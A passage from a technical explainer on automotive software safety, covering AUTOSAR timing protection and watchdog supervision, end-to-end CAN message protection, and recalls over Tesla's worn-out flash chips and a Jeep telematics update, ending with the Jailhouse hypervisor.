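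The operating system typically uses a timer interrupt to enforce its limits, including the lock budget. A program that could disable every interrupt could disable this one too, and then exceed its budget without being stopped. AUTOSAR notes that on some hardware the function for disabling all interrupts may therefore have to leave the timer interrupt active, and it requires suppliers to document such exceptions.

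Time frames also protect against devices that interrupt too often. AUTOSAR gives the example of a "babbling idiot", a source that sends interrupts without pause, such as a network controller that interrupts the core for every message another ECU sends. When an interrupt arrives too early, the operating system does not run its handler. For time-frame violations, the hook can only allow the early start, suppress it or shut down the operating system. It cannot terminate the supervised task, because that task may not be running and the program that tried to start it may be at fault instead.

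### Setting the budgets

In theory, the log's execution budget could be anywhere between 1 and 3.75 ms. At 3.75 ms, two runs of the log bring the steering's response time to 2.5 + 2 × 3.75 = 10 ms, exactly the deadline. A generous budget leaves no room for further tasks, while a budget close to 1 ms could terminate a fault-free log if the engineers had slightly underestimated its longest run.

The sum in the formula covers every higher-priority task and interrupt, so the result is invalid if any one of them has no limit. Timing protection always applies to non-trusted partitions, but the integrator has to turn it on for trusted ones. "Category 1" interrupt routines bypass the operating system, so it cannot limit them. AUTOSAR discourages combining them with timing protection, because a timing error during such a routine may leave the operating system's data inconsistent.

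Terminating a QM task for using 1.6 ms instead of 1.5 is also harsh, since the task may have been about to finish. The November 2025 release added a gentler alternative called a deferrable server. When a task with this setting uses up its budget, the operating system suspends it and runs something else. The task resumes where it stopped once a timer or another program has refilled its budget. If the task holds a lock when its budget runs out, the operating system suspends it only after it releases the lock, so the lock budget is still needed.

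If the log is only suspended when its budget runs out, it could use 1.5 ms just before a refill and another 1.5 ms right after, for 3 ms in a row. If the stored budget can never exceed 1.5 ms, the steering's response time rises from 4 to 5.5 ms, which is still safe. But suspending the log does not trigger the protection hook, so some other mechanism has to detect a log stuck in an endless loop, which would use up its budget after every refill without producing a sample.

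### Checking that the steering task actually runs

The limits stop tasks from taking too much time, but staying within them does not mean that the steering assistance has done its work, because a task that stops entirely never exceeds its budget. AUTOSAR has a separate module, the Watchdog Manager, to check that the work is done.

Developers insert calls at important points in a program, called checkpoints, which tell the Watchdog Manager that the program has reached them. The module combines three kinds of supervision:

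- **Alive supervision** counts how often a program reaches a checkpoint in a given period. The steering assistance should report about five times in 50 ms, so the developer might accept between four and six reports.
- **Deadline supervision** measures the time between two checkpoints and compares it with a minimum and a maximum.
- **Logical supervision** checks the order of the checkpoints against a graph of permitted sequences. It can detect, for instance, that the steering assistance has skipped its check of the sensor values and gone straight to the motor.

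AUTOSAR acknowledges that deadline supervision can miss a failure because the Watchdog Manager compares the times only when the program reaches the second checkpoint. The module detects the delay if the steering assistance takes 9 ms instead of 3, but it reports no error if the steering assistance never reaches that checkpoint.

Suppose a bug makes the steering assistance return immediately after its first checkpoint in every run, before computing a new motor current. Deadline supervision does not detect this. Alive supervision also misses it if it counts the first checkpoint, which the program still reaches every 10 ms, but detects it within one counting period if it counts the last checkpoint. Logical supervision can detect it too, provided the graph does not allow the first checkpoint twice in a row. The developer therefore has to combine the methods and place the checkpoints with such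 failures in mind.

More checkpoints make more failures detectable, but they also make the configuration larger and more complex, and mistakes in it harder to find. The Watchdog Manager also allows each checkpoint to belong to only one graph, and it cannot follow the order of checkpoints in programs that run concurrently.

The Watchdog Manager also controls the hardware watchdog. It works out a status for each supervised program, combines these into a status for the whole microcontroller, and stops servicing the hardware watchdog if it detects a serious failure. If alive supervision had covered the Camry's throttle task, the task's reports would have ceased when it stopped, and the hardware watchdog would have reset the microcontroller. This works only for programs the developer has chosen to supervise.

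If a fault would make the log run for 4 ms, its execution budget stops it after 1.5 ms, and the steering assistance continues. With supervision alone, the Watchdog Manager would detect that the steering assistance was late, perhaps tens of milliseconds afterwards, but not that the log was responsible. A reset would then restart both programs, and the log might overrun again. However, supervision can detect delays that no budget covers, including those from a forgotten interrupt routine.

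### Recovery without a partition restart

The mildest reaction is to let the supervised component handle the error itself. The Watchdog Manager can notify the component, which might then use substitute values, or it can record the failure for the diagnostic system. The component can handle the error only if it still works well enough to respond.

The operating system can also terminate a task or a whole partition. Terminating the QM partition stops its tasks, timers and interrupt sources, while the steering assistance keeps running. If the operating system cannot attribute an error to a task, it terminates the running partition instead. If it cannot identify a partition either, it shuts down.

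Until recently, AUTOSAR allowed a faulty partition to restart while the others continued, an option between terminating the partition and resetting the chip. AUTOSAR introduced partition restart in 2010 as a way to recover from supervision failures, according to the change history in its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020). Release R24-11, of November 2024, removed the option from the standard, so a terminated partition now stays terminated until the software restarts.

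The change notes give no reason for the removal, but AUTOSAR describes a difficulty with stopping any one partition cleanly. Non-trusted code often has to call trusted code, for example to use a driver. If the operating system terminates the QM partition during such a call, it may leave the driver's data half-updated. The operating system can delay its reaction to an exceeded time budget until the call returns, but another task in the same partition might cause a violation in the meantime.

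Integrators can have the operating system prevent the partition's other tasks from running during such calls, but this may delay other partitions on the same core. They can instead allow only the partition's highest-priority tasks to make the calls. If the trusted code causes a memory violation during a call, the operating system allows only a shutdown in response.

The remaining way to bring a terminated program back is to reset the microcontroller. The Watchdog Manager can do this immediately, or it can stop servicing the hardware watchdog and wait for it to time out. In both cases all the software restarts, including the steering assistance. If start-up takes 300 ms, a car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres without that assistance.

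It is sensible to leave the vibration log off until the driver next starts the car. The decision is harder when the driver needs the terminated program, such as an ASIL B warning display on the same chip. The integrator then has to choose between letting the car continue without the warnings and briefly interrupting the steering assistance to restore them.

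## Protected messages between controllers

Memory partitions and time budgets protect programs inside one ECU, but safety functions also depend on data from other ECUs. For example, when a driver-assistance controller detects a stationary car ahead, it has to send a brake request to the brake controller. That message can be damaged, delayed or lost anywhere along the way.

Suppose the assistance controller sends the request every 10 milliseconds. The message passes through several layers of communication software and a network chip onto a CAN bus, the most common type of network in cars. A gateway, an ECU that connects the car's networks, copies the message to a second bus. The message then passes through similar layers in reverse order in the brake controller. Developing all of this hardware and software to ASIL D would be expensive.

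End-to-end (E2E) protection avoids most of that cost by treating the route as unreliable. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on E2E* (2020) defines the aim as safe transmission at every integrity level over "a non-safety-related communication path". The sender adds control data to the message, and the receiver uses that data to check what arrives.

CAN's own checksum covers only one cable. The gateway's network chip verifies this checksum and removes it. If a bit then flips in the gateway's memory, the outgoing chip calculates a new, valid checksum for the wrong content. The E2E checksum travels unchanged from sender to receiver, so it no longer matches the altered content.

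### Four checks on one message

Under Profile 1, the oldest of the standard E2E formats, an eight-byte brake request could look like this:

| Byte | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 213 | 7 | 30 | 0 |
| Meaning | Checksum | Counter | Braking at 3.0 m/s² | Unused |

The receiver makes four checks:

- The counter should rise by one with each message.
- The Data ID is a number that identifies this particular message, here 291. Sender and receiver both know it. Profile 1 normally leaves it out of the message but includes it in the checksum calculation.
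- The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the Data ID and the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and transmits the remainder. The receiver repeats the calculation.
- The timeout limits how long the receiver waits for a new message.

If a flipped bit turns the 30 into 14, the receiver calculates 193 instead of 213 and rejects the message. If the gateway delivers a message with the same content but Data ID 292, its checksum is 243, which also fails to match.

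AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) assigns checks to the communication faults that ISO 26262 lists in its annex on interference. For the brake request, they work as follows:

| Fault | Example | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The gateway sends request 7 twice | The counter stays the same |
| Loss | A full queue drops three requests | The counter jumps by four |
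| Delay | The gateway holds a request for 50 ms | Several checks find no new message |
| Incorrect sequence | Request 8 arrives before request 7 | The counter goes backwards |
| Corruption | A bit flips in the gateway's memory | The checksum is wrong |
| Insertion, masquerade or incorrect addressing | A seat-heating message arrives as a brake request | The Data ID does not match |
| Different information at different receivers | One of two receivers gets a damaged copy | The checksum is wrong at that receiver |
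| Information at only some receivers | One of two receivers gets nothing | That receiver's counter check or timeout fails |
| Blocked channel | Another ECU floods the bus | The timeout expires |

AUTOSAR warns that these checks may miss loss and delay if the sender or receiver does not run its E2E function periodically. If a controller sends a message only once, in response to an event, the receiver has no expected arrival time to check against and cannot detect that the message is missing.

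### What the receiver does with the result

Each check produces a status, such as "OK", "repeated", "wrong sequence" or "no new data". Another status, "OK, some lost", means the counter has skipped a few values but is still within a limit the developer has set. The first message gets its own status because there is no earlier counter value to compare with its own.

Since 2014, the standard has also included a state machine that combines these results into an overall status for the connection. The developer decides how many errors it tolerates. If a communication fault becomes hazardous after 100 milliseconds and the brake controller needs 40 milliseconds to react, 60 milliseconds remain to detect the fault, which is enough time for six messages.

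A receiver should tolerate fewer checksum errors than counter errors, because a wrong checksum almost always means corruption, while a skipped counter value may mean that a message was slightly late. AUTOSAR therefore requires a limit on the number of checksum errors a receiver tolerates. With an 8-bit checksum, about one randomly scrambled message in 256 passes. If the receiver treats the connection as failed at the third checksum error, the chance that it has already accepted a scrambled message is about 1.2%.

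The E2E functions report the fault, and the receiving program must decide how to react. It can usually ignore a faulty automatic brake request, because the driver can still use the pedal. If the pedal itself sends its position over the network, ignoring faulty messages could leave the driver without brakes.

### Profiles 1, 2 and 4

A profile fixes which control data a message carries and how the receiver checks them.

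| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 8 bits | 8 bits, with a different divisor | 32 bits |
| Counter | 4 bits, 0 to 14 | 4 bits, 0 to 15 | 16 bits, 0 to 65,535 |
| Counter repeats after (at 10 ms) | 150 ms | 160 ms | About 11 minutes |
| Data ID | 16 bits, normally not sent | 8 bits, from a list of 16, not sent | 32 bits, sent |
| Length field | None | None | 16 bits |
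| Space needed | 12 bits, or 16 if part of the Data ID is sent | 12 bits | 12 bytes |
| Longest message | 30 bytes for ASIL D | 42 bytes for ASIL D | 4,096 bytes |

The small profiles suit classic CAN, where a message holds at most eight bytes of data. Profile 4's control data alone would not fit. Profile 4 is more useful on Ethernet, where messages are longer and may vary in length.

A short counter can fail to detect replayed messages. If a gateway bug made a buffer of 16 messages replay endlessly, the Profile 2 counter would still run from 0 to 15 and start again, as it should, and every checksum would be correct. The brake controller would keep accepting the same 160 milliseconds of old requests. Under Profile 4, the buffer would have to hold 65,536 messages to have the same effect.

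AUTOSAR's *Specification of SW-C End-to-End Communication Protection Library* (2025, release R25-11) covers 15 end-to-end protection profiles: 1, 2, 4, 4m, 5, 6, 7, 7m, 8, 8m, 11, 22, 44, 44m and 76. AUTOSAR keeps Profiles 1 and 2 only for compatibility and tells new projects to use Profiles 11 and 22. The "m" profiles protect requests and replies between programs and identify the program that made the request. AUTOSAR added Profile 76, the newest, in November 2024.

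### Why eight bits run out

A 16-bit Data ID has 65,536 possible values, but an 8-bit checksum has only 256, so for any given message content, 256 different Data IDs produce the same checksum. In Profile 1, for example, the IDs 291 and 7,202 give the same CRC checksum whatever the content, so a receiver that expects one will never detect that the gateway keeps delivering the other.

The developer can avoid this by using only IDs that never coincide, but AUTOSAR puts the maximum number of such IDs at 255. In a car with 100 ECUs, that allows an average of two to three protected messages per ECU.

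Profile 2 avoids the limit by changing the Data ID with every message. The counter selects the ID from a list of 16, and each protected message has its own list. Two lists may contain the same ID at one counter value and different IDs at the next, so the receiver detects a misrouted message after a few cycles. This delay is acceptable only if a single wrong message cannot violate the safety goal. A single wrong brake request probably can't, since 10 milliseconds of braking at 8 m/s² slows the car by only 0.3 km/h.

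Message length also limits the protection. A CRC detects every single-bit error, but in longer messages, more combinations of flipped bits can cancel out and go undetected. In Profile 1's checksum, two flipped bits cancel out if they are 255 positions apart. This cannot happen in a 30-byte message, which has only 240 bits, and that probably helps to explain the profile's 30-byte limit. In Profile 2, two flipped bits cancel out if they are 127 positions apart. At the profile's maximum length of 42 bytes, about one in 190 two-bit errors goes undetected.

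A checksum's Hamming distance is the smallest number of flipped bits that can turn one valid message into another. According to AUTOSAR, Profile 4's divisor gives long messages a greater Hamming distance than Ethernet's 32-bit checksum does.

### How many corrupted messages get through

The assistance controller sends a brake request every 10 milliseconds, or 360,000 an hour. If one in a million has its content randomly scrambled and still passes any checks by the network itself, the E2E check receives an average of 0.36 corrupted messages an hour.

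| | 8-bit checksum | 32-bit checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a scrambled message passes | 1 in 256 | 1 in about 4.3 billion |
| Accepted wrong messages per hour | About 1.4 in 1,000 | About 8 in 100 billion |
| Average time between them, for one car | About 710 hours | About 12 billion hours |
| In a million cars driven an hour a day | About 510,000 a year | About one in 33 years |

Real checksums usually miss fewer faults than this because most faults do not scramble the whole message. A stray particle typically flips one bit, and electrical interference often damages a few neighbouring ones. An 8-bit CRC detects all single-bit errors and any damage confined to eight consecutive bits. The 1 in 256 figure applies to faults that replace the content with something unrelated, such as a software bug that copies the wrong block of memory.

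The E2E divisor also has to differ from the one the network uses. Otherwise, an error that passes the network's check could pass the E2E check for the same reason.

The hourly rates in the table assume that one message in a million is corrupted, and this assumption matters as much as the size of the checksum. If a damaged gateway corrupts one message in a thousand, every rate rises a thousandfold. AUTOSAR therefore says that using the E2E library is not enough for ASIL D. Developers must also show that the chosen profile detects enough errors in their particular network, given factors such as hardware failure rates, the number of ECUs and the use of gateways.

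### The software that applies the protection

The E2E functions need the same ASIL as the message they protect, because a faulty check could accept a corrupted message. AUTOSAR suggests developing the library to the highest ASIL so that developers can reuse it for less critical messages.

How much other software has to be trustworthy depends on where the protection begins. In an older method, a wrapper around each software component added the control data before the message left the component, so the runtime environment did not have to be reliable. AUTOSAR has since replaced the wrapper with a "transformer" that the runtime environment calls, partly because the wrapper relied on technology outside the standard. AUTOSAR allows the transformer only if the runtime environment works reliably, so a developer who switches to it has to include the runtime environment in the safety argument.

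Gateways can also break the protection. A simple gateway copies the message with its control data intact, but if a gateway has to convert a CAN message into a different format for Ethernet, the old checksum no longer matches. The gateway then has to check the incoming message, convert it and add new protection. The data are unprotected during the conversion, so the conversion software becomes safety-related.

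A gateway that put a valid checksum on a corrupted message would hide the fault from the brake controller. AUTOSAR provides a "forward" function to prevent this. If the incoming message failed its checksum test, the function uses a Data ID one higher than the correct one, so that the next receiver also rejects the message. For a repeated message, it reuses the previous counter value.

### Late or wrong data in valid messages

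AUTOSAR acknowledges that E2E protection cannot guarantee up-to-date data, because the profiles contain no time stamps. For example, a delay can build up slowly if a gateway forwards only 99 brake requests a second while the assistance controller sends 100. The queue grows by one message each second. After 20 seconds, requests arrive about 200 milliseconds late, during which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 5 metres.

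The brake controller detects very little of this. About once a second, it finds no new message, which a typical configuration would tolerate. The counter never skips a value, and all the checksums are correct. The brake controller could detect the delay if the sender included the time of measurement in the data and both ECUs had synchronised clocks.

E2E protection also does not check whether the content makes sense. If the assistance software misclassifies a bridge as a stationary car and requests full braking, the sender packs the request correctly and the receiver accepts it. As with the overflowing speed variable, the remedy is to check plausibility in the receiver or to develop the sending program to an adequate ASIL.

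### When another ECU blocks the bus

If two ECUs on a CAN bus start sending at the same moment, the message with the higher priority goes first and the other waits. At a common speed of 500,000 bits per second, an eight-byte message takes roughly a quarter of a millisecond, so about 40 fit into each 10-millisecond cycle. A faulty ECU that sends high-priority messages without pause can fill all 40 places and keep a lower-priority brake request off the bus indefinitely.

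The brake controller will detect within a few cycles that no requests are arriving, but this does not help the assistance controller get one through. Preventing the blockage requires a mechanism in the network. A bus guardian is hardware, separate from the ECU's normal network controller, that lets the ECU transmit only during its assigned times. On Ethernet, a switch can measure how much each sender transmits and discard anything above its allowance. Both mechanisms limit access to the network much as an execution budget limits access to a processor core.

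These mechanisms have to be independent of the ECU they restrain. If the faulty ECU's own software decides when it may transmit, the fault may also disable the limit. If a message is essential, a second network can provide another route, as long as the same ECU cannot block both.

### Faults and attacks

All the probabilities above assume that errors happen by chance, but an attacker can choose an error that the check will miss. Someone with access to the bus could cancel the brake request in the example by changing the 30 to 0 and the checksum from 213 to 66. The brake controller would accept the altered message. The formula is public, and anyone who has recorded one valid message can work out the new checksum without knowing the Data ID, even if the checksum is 32 bits long.

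Stopping such a forgery requires a secret key that only legitimate ECUs hold. The sender can use the key to calculate a message authentication code, which resembles a checksum, but an attacker without the key can only guess the code. The code must also cover a counter or time stamp that does not soon repeat, since an attacker could otherwise record a genuine brake request and send it again later.

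In 2015, security researchers showed they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They entered through the entertainment system and sent commands to other parts of the car, including the brakes. The manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The case helped make security engineering a separate discipline in the car industry, alongside functional safety. The discipline's main standard, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in 2021.

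Authentication has a similar limit to E2E protection. An attacker who takes over the assistance controller can use its key to send false brake requests with valid codes. AUTOSAR therefore lists secure boot, which checks a computer's software before running it, and secure key storage alongside the authentication of communication partners. It also says developers must follow ISO 26262 when building and integrating encryption and signing software, even though these functions are not directly safety-related. A bug in the code that verifies signatures could make the brake controller reject every genuine request.

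## Tesla's touchscreen computer: a flash chip worn out by logging

In about 135,000 Tesla cars, programs on the touchscreen computer wore out a memory chip over a period of years, whereas a stray write or an overrunning task does its damage within milliseconds or seconds. When the chip wore out, drivers lost the rear camera image, the windscreen defogging controls and some warning sounds.

Tesla calls its touchscreen computer the media control unit (MCU). The version it built until March 2018 contains an 8-gigabyte flash chip, which keeps its data when the power is off. The chip is an eMMC, a package that combines flash memory with a small controller.

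### From eleven complaints to a recall

The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in June 2020 after 11 complaints about touchscreens that had failed after 3.9 to 6.3 years of service. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2020), covered an estimated 63,000 Model S cars. Tesla then supplied records of 12,523 warranty and other claims for replaced units. In November, NHTSA's second *ODI Resume* (2020) widened the investigation to 158,716 cars and reported that over 30% of the units from certain build months had failed.

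On 13 January 2021, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla to issue a recall. By July 2020, 14.2% to 17.3% of the units in Model S cars from model years 2012 to 2015 had failed, compared with 1.9% to 4.1% of those in the 2016 to 2018 cars. NHTSA attributed the gap mainly to age. Tesla had confirmed that every unit would eventually fail, and expected replacements to peak in early 2022.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) followed on 29 January. Recall 21V-035 covers 134,951 cars: the Model S from 2012 to 2018 and the Model X from 2016 to 2018. The recall excludes cars that already had a newer Intel-based computer, which probably explains much of the difference from the number of cars NHTSA investigated.

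### How writing wears out flash memory

A flash cell stores data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer of oxide. The chip programs the cell by using a high voltage to drive electrons through the oxide, and erases it by pulling them back out. Each program/erase cycle weakens the oxide slightly, as the flash manufacturer Kioxia explains, until the cell can no longer hold its charge reliably. Because a flash chip erases whole blocks of cells at a time, manufacturers state its endurance in cycles per block, and Tesla's chip was rated for 3,000.

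The controller delays the end by spreading writes over the chip, which engineers call wear levelling, and by replacing failed blocks from a reserve. If it spreads the writes evenly, the life of the chip is:

life in days = capacity × cycle limit / volume written per day

The chip can absorb 8 × 3,000 = 24,000 gigabytes (GB) in total. Tesla gave NHTSA three different daily rates, which lead to very different lifetimes:

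| Cycles per block per day | Volume written to the cells per day | Time to 3,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6 GB | 11.7 years |
| 1.4 | 11.2 GB | 5.9 years |
| 1.5 | 12 GB | 5.5 years |

Embedded Computing Design's *Tesla's Failing Vehicles Due to Worn Out eMMCs. What happened?* (2021) quotes Tesla as giving a nominal rate of 0.7 cycles a day and a 95th-percentile rate of 1.5. Yet Tesla (2021) called 1.4 "a reasonable average daily use" in its reply to the recall request. The lower rate may describe cars after updates that reduced writing to the chip. If the average had been 1.4 from the start, many of the oldest cars would have passed 3,000 cycles by July 2020, when they were seven or eight years old. Since no more than 17.3% had failed in any model year, either average use was lower or many chips outlasted their rating.

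### The evidence for logging

The claim that logs wore out the chip comes mainly from independent repairers. *Tesla Cars Have A Memory Problem* reports that Jason Hughes, who repairs these units, told InsideEVs the cars wrote "hundreds of MB per day" of logs that were almost useless in customers' cars. Hughes said he had first warned Tesla in late 2015. Two other repair shops blamed excessive writing to the chip. All three earn money from such repairs, but they had also taken failed units apart.

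The volume of the logs cannot explain the wear by itself. At 300 megabytes (MB) a day, the chip would last 24,000 GB / 0.3 GB per day = 80,000 days, or about 219 years. Part of the explanation is write amplification, in which the chip writes much more data than the program sends it. Flash chips write in pages of several kilobytes. If a program immediately saves a 200-byte log entry and the page holds 8 kilobytes, the chip writes about 40 times as much data as the program sent. Tuxera's *How to design dashcams and DVRs that don’t fail* also notes that the software must have written much less than the 5.6 GB a day that was written to the cells.

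Lack of free space may have made this worse. Hughes said that Tesla's firmware had grown from about 300 MB to 1 GB, and that together with maps, music and other stored data it left almost no unused space for wear levelling. If wear levelling had used only 2 GB of the chip, writing the same 5.6 GB a day would have put each block in that area through 2.8 cycles a day, and those blocks would have reached 3,000 cycles in under three years. How far the controller could spread wear to the rest of the chip by moving rarely changed data is not public.

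Tesla attributed the rate of wear to use of the central display, especially while driving or charging, and did not single out logging. Its updates reduced how much the software wrote to the chip, which is consistent with the repairers' diagnosis. Logging was probably a major cause, but nobody has published a breakdown of the writes by program.

### From a worn block to a missing camera image

When the reserve runs out, the controller can no longer keep the file system intact, and the display software that depends on those files fails. There were often earlier symptoms, such as slower startup, more frequent touchscreen resets, and intermittent loss of the mobile connection or navigation. Eventually the screen went black and stayed that way until the chip was replaced.

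The failed display computer took several other functions with it. Tesla's updates in 2020 changed what happened to them:

| Function | After the chip failed | After the chip failed, with the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Rear camera | No image in reverse gear | The image still appears |
| Windscreen defogging and defrosting | The driver could lose the controls | The settings last for the rest of the drive; later drives start at 22 °C with defrosting on |
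| Turn signals | No sound or dashboard arrow; the exterior lights could fail on later drives | Lights and sounds work normally |
| Driver-assistance alerts | Chimes could be missing | Chimes work normally |

One driver could not clear fogged windows because the climate controls were inaccessible, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Upgrades Safety Probe Into Nearly 159,000 Tesla Vehicles* (2020). The failure could also limit how fast and how fully the battery charged, but it did not affect braking, steering, speed control or the airbags. When NHTSA closed its investigation in 2024, it had counted 15,949 reports and claims and no crashes or injuries.

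Tesla restored the camera image and the turn signals on computers whose chips were still worn out (right-hand column of the table), so neither function inherently needed a healthy chip. The original software had made the exterior turn signal lights depend on storage inside an entertainment computer. Tesla restored them by changing the control logic that activated them.

### Wear or defect?

In its recall request, NHTSA argued that five or six years was too short a life for a part "integral to providing the driver with safety functions", since cars generally last far longer. It also said that Tesla's updates did not do enough to fix the problem, and that federal law requires a formal recall for a safety defect.

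Tesla answered two weeks later that a part that wears out as expected is not defective. It cited a 1975 court decision, *United States v. General Motors*, under which manufacturers need not build parts that never fail, and it compared the chip to brakes, lights and tires. Tesla said that the chip met an industry-standard rating of 3,000 cycles and that NHTSA had shown no evidence that five to six years was unusually short. It also argued that designing such electronics to last as long as the car would be economically, if not technically, infeasible. Tesla added that drivers without a rear image could use their mirrors and look over their shoulders.

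The comparison with brake pads is weak in one respect, because owners expect to replace brake pads and garages check them routinely, but few owners could have known about a chip soldered inside the touchscreen computer. Tesla did not warn owners of a coming failure until an update in late 2020 added an alert one to six months ahead. Before the recall, Tesla replaced the whole unit, which cost between $2,000 and $5,000 according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Widespread Tesla Media Control Unit Failures*.

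Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting that there was a defect. According to the article *Tesla will recall 134,000 vehicles affected by inevitable eMMC failure*, NHTSA then told Tesla that denying a safety risk had "no force or effect" on the company's duty to complete the recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, still described the wear as a "premature failure". But the agency's recall request had been explicitly tentative, and the recall ended the dispute before NHTSA had to make a formal decision that Tesla could have challenged in court.

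Under the recall, Tesla installs the updates and replaces the chip's circuit board with one carrying a 64 GB chip. If the new chip also tolerates 3,000 cycles, 192,000 GB can be written to it, enough for about 47 years at 11.2 GB a day. Parts were scarce initially, so Tesla used wear data from the cars to decide which chips to replace first. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V035* (2026) lists 117,716 cars, or 87% of those recalled, as remedied almost five years after Tesla began notifying owners.

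### Was this interference under ISO 26262?

The worn chip made the display software fail, and that failure disabled the camera image and the defogging controls. This is a cascading failure.

The beginning of the chain is harder to classify. If the repairers are right, the logging programs did what their developers intended, and every write succeeded. This is Haworth's problem of the healthy program that causes harm, except that here the harm built up over several years. In the 2018 edition's framework for dependent failures, the flash chip would come under "shared resources".

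Whether the design lacked freedom from interference depends on the safety requirements, and the ASIL ratings of the affected functions are not public. The rear camera's rating, for example, would depend on the analyst's assumptions. An analyst might assume serious injuries (S2), frequent reversing (E4) and a driver who can easily turn around to look (C1), which gives ASIL A. If the analyst instead treats a black screen as controllable in general (C0), the function needs no ASIL. If every affected function was QM, the failure violated no safety requirement and the design met the definition of freedom from interference, despite the recall. If any of them had an ASIL, Tesla needed evidence that programs with a lower rating could not disable it by wearing out the chip.

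NHTSA's view that the failure posed an unreasonable risk does not settle this, because US defect law doesn't use ASILs. ISO also published its standard only in 2011, shortly before Tesla began building these cars, so much of their design may predate the standard.

The case supports separating computers. Thousands of touchscreen units failed, some probably while the car was moving, but NHTSA found no effect on braking or steering.

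### A budget for the life of the car

Memory partitions and time budgets would not have caught this fault. A logging program that writes to its own file stays within its permitted address range, and it may need only a fraction of a millisecond each time. Its time budget resets for each run, while the wear on the flash chip's oxide is permanent. Dividing the chip into separate file systems would not necessarily have helped either, because the controller can spread the writes from all of them over the same cells.

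Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem too. At 1.4 cycles a day, a month of continuous testing would use 42 of the chip's 3,000 cycles, and the computer would work normally throughout.

Preventing such wear requires a budget for how much data is written over the whole life of the car. If a carmaker wants this chip to last 15 years, its cells can absorb about 4.4 GB a day. If write amplification multiplies every write by ten, all the programs together can write 440 MB a day. One team might write 300 MB of logs a day, another 100 MB of maps and a third 200 MB of music. Each team is within the limit, but together they write 600 MB a day, and the chip lasts only 11 years. Robert Cotran, one of the repairers, suspected that something similar had happened at Tesla, with teams unaware of how much the others were logging.

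Someone therefore has to be responsible for the total amount that all the programs write to the chip, and the storage software has to enforce each program's share. When a program exceeds its share, the software could discard the least important entries or keep them in RAM. Cotran and Hughes moved the logs to RAM in the units they repaired, which means the logs are lost whenever the computer restarts. Storing logs on a separate chip is safer for the critical software, and Tesla already did this in the same car with another set of logs, which went to a removable memory card, according to Jalopnik.

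A program can also slowly exhaust other resources, by reserving main memory it never releases or filling a disk with files it never deletes. These failures are easier to repair than a worn-out flash chip, because restarting the computer recovers the memory and deleting files frees the disk space. They can still disable every program that shares the resource, and a short test can miss them because they develop slowly.

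Each software update can invalidate a calculation that was sound when the car left the factory, because new features may write more data and larger firmware leaves less free space.

### A Jeep update that cut the drive power

In October 2025, an update caused interference within days, and some drivers of plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers from model years 2023 to 2025 suddenly lost propulsion. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) lists the component involved as the software of the telematics module, which connects the car to the mobile network. The manufacturer opened its investigation on 14 October, the same day NHTSA told it of more than 200 complaints. The resulting recall, 25V710, covers 24,238 cars. Carscoops reported that drivers got no warning but that no accidents were on record.

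According to FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, the update could cause incomplete communication between the telematics module and the hybrid control processor, which could make the processor reset. A reset during driving could cause the car to lose drive power.

This is a cascading failure from a communications unit to propulsion, although the ASILs are again not public. Separate computers did not prevent it, because the hybrid processor depended on the exchange with the telematics module. The manufacturer blamed the telematics software, while NHTSA (2025) filed the recall under the hybrid power control unit's software. Engineers could have prevented the failure in either unit. The telematics update should have preserved the communication, and the hybrid processor should have been able to keep the vehicle driving without it. End-to-end checks can detect missing messages,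 but they don't help if the receiver responds by resetting.

According to WardsAuto, the company first changed its back-end systems to prevent further power losses while it worked on a permanent remedy. A carmaker can safely update non-critical software separately only if the critical part tolerates anything the updated software might send or fail to send. Testing the new telematics software by itself cannot show that it does.

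## Jailhouse and other hypervisors: separate virtual machines on one chip

The instrument cluster shows the driver the car's speed and warning lights, so at least part of its software usually has an ASIL. The entertainment system next to it is QM. Running both on one chip saves space, weight, power and money, as Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta point out in *Certify the Uncertified* (2022). The 2021 chip shortage, which cost the car industry an estimated $60 billion to $100 billion in sales, gave carmakers another reason to use fewer chips.

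Maps and media players usually need Linux or Android, while the instruments need an operating system small enough to assess and quick enough to react on time. A hypervisor lets both run on one chip by dividing it into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, or "guest".

A static partitioning hypervisor divides the chip between virtual machines once, when the hypervisor is built or started, whereas hypervisors in data centres switch many virtual machines between a few cores. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) gives three defining properties: each virtual machine has its own cores, its memory is fixed in advance, and it has exclusive use of its devices and their interrupts.

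Since no two virtual machines share a core, the hypervisor needs no scheduler or time budgets. This keeps its code small, according to *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026). However, an idle core in one virtual machine cannot take on work from a busy core in another.

### A chip divided into two cells

Jailhouse is an open-source static partitioning hypervisor that began at Siemens. It calls its virtual machines cells. A developer describes each cell in a configuration file, which for a four-core chip with 4,096 MB of memory might contain the following (the values are illustrative):

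| | Entertainment cell | Instrument cell |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | QM | ASIL B |
| Operating system | Linux | Small real-time system |
| Cores | 0, 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Private memory | 0 to 3,072 MB | 3,072 to 3,328 MB |
| Devices | Touchscreen, network, Bluetooth, flash storage | CAN controller, instrument display |
| Shared buffer of 1 MB | Read and write | Read only |

Jailhouse starts in an unusual way, which Ramsauer, Kiszka and colleagues (2017) describe in *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)*:

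1. Linux boots normally on all four cores and sets up the hardware.
2. A module in the Linux kernel loads the hypervisor. Jailhouse takes control of the chip and lets Linux continue inside the first virtual machine, the "root cell".
3. Linux gives up core 3 and everything else that the configuration file assigns to the instruments. Jailhouse blocks Linux from using these resources again.
4. Linux loads the instrument software into the new cell, and core 3 starts to run it.

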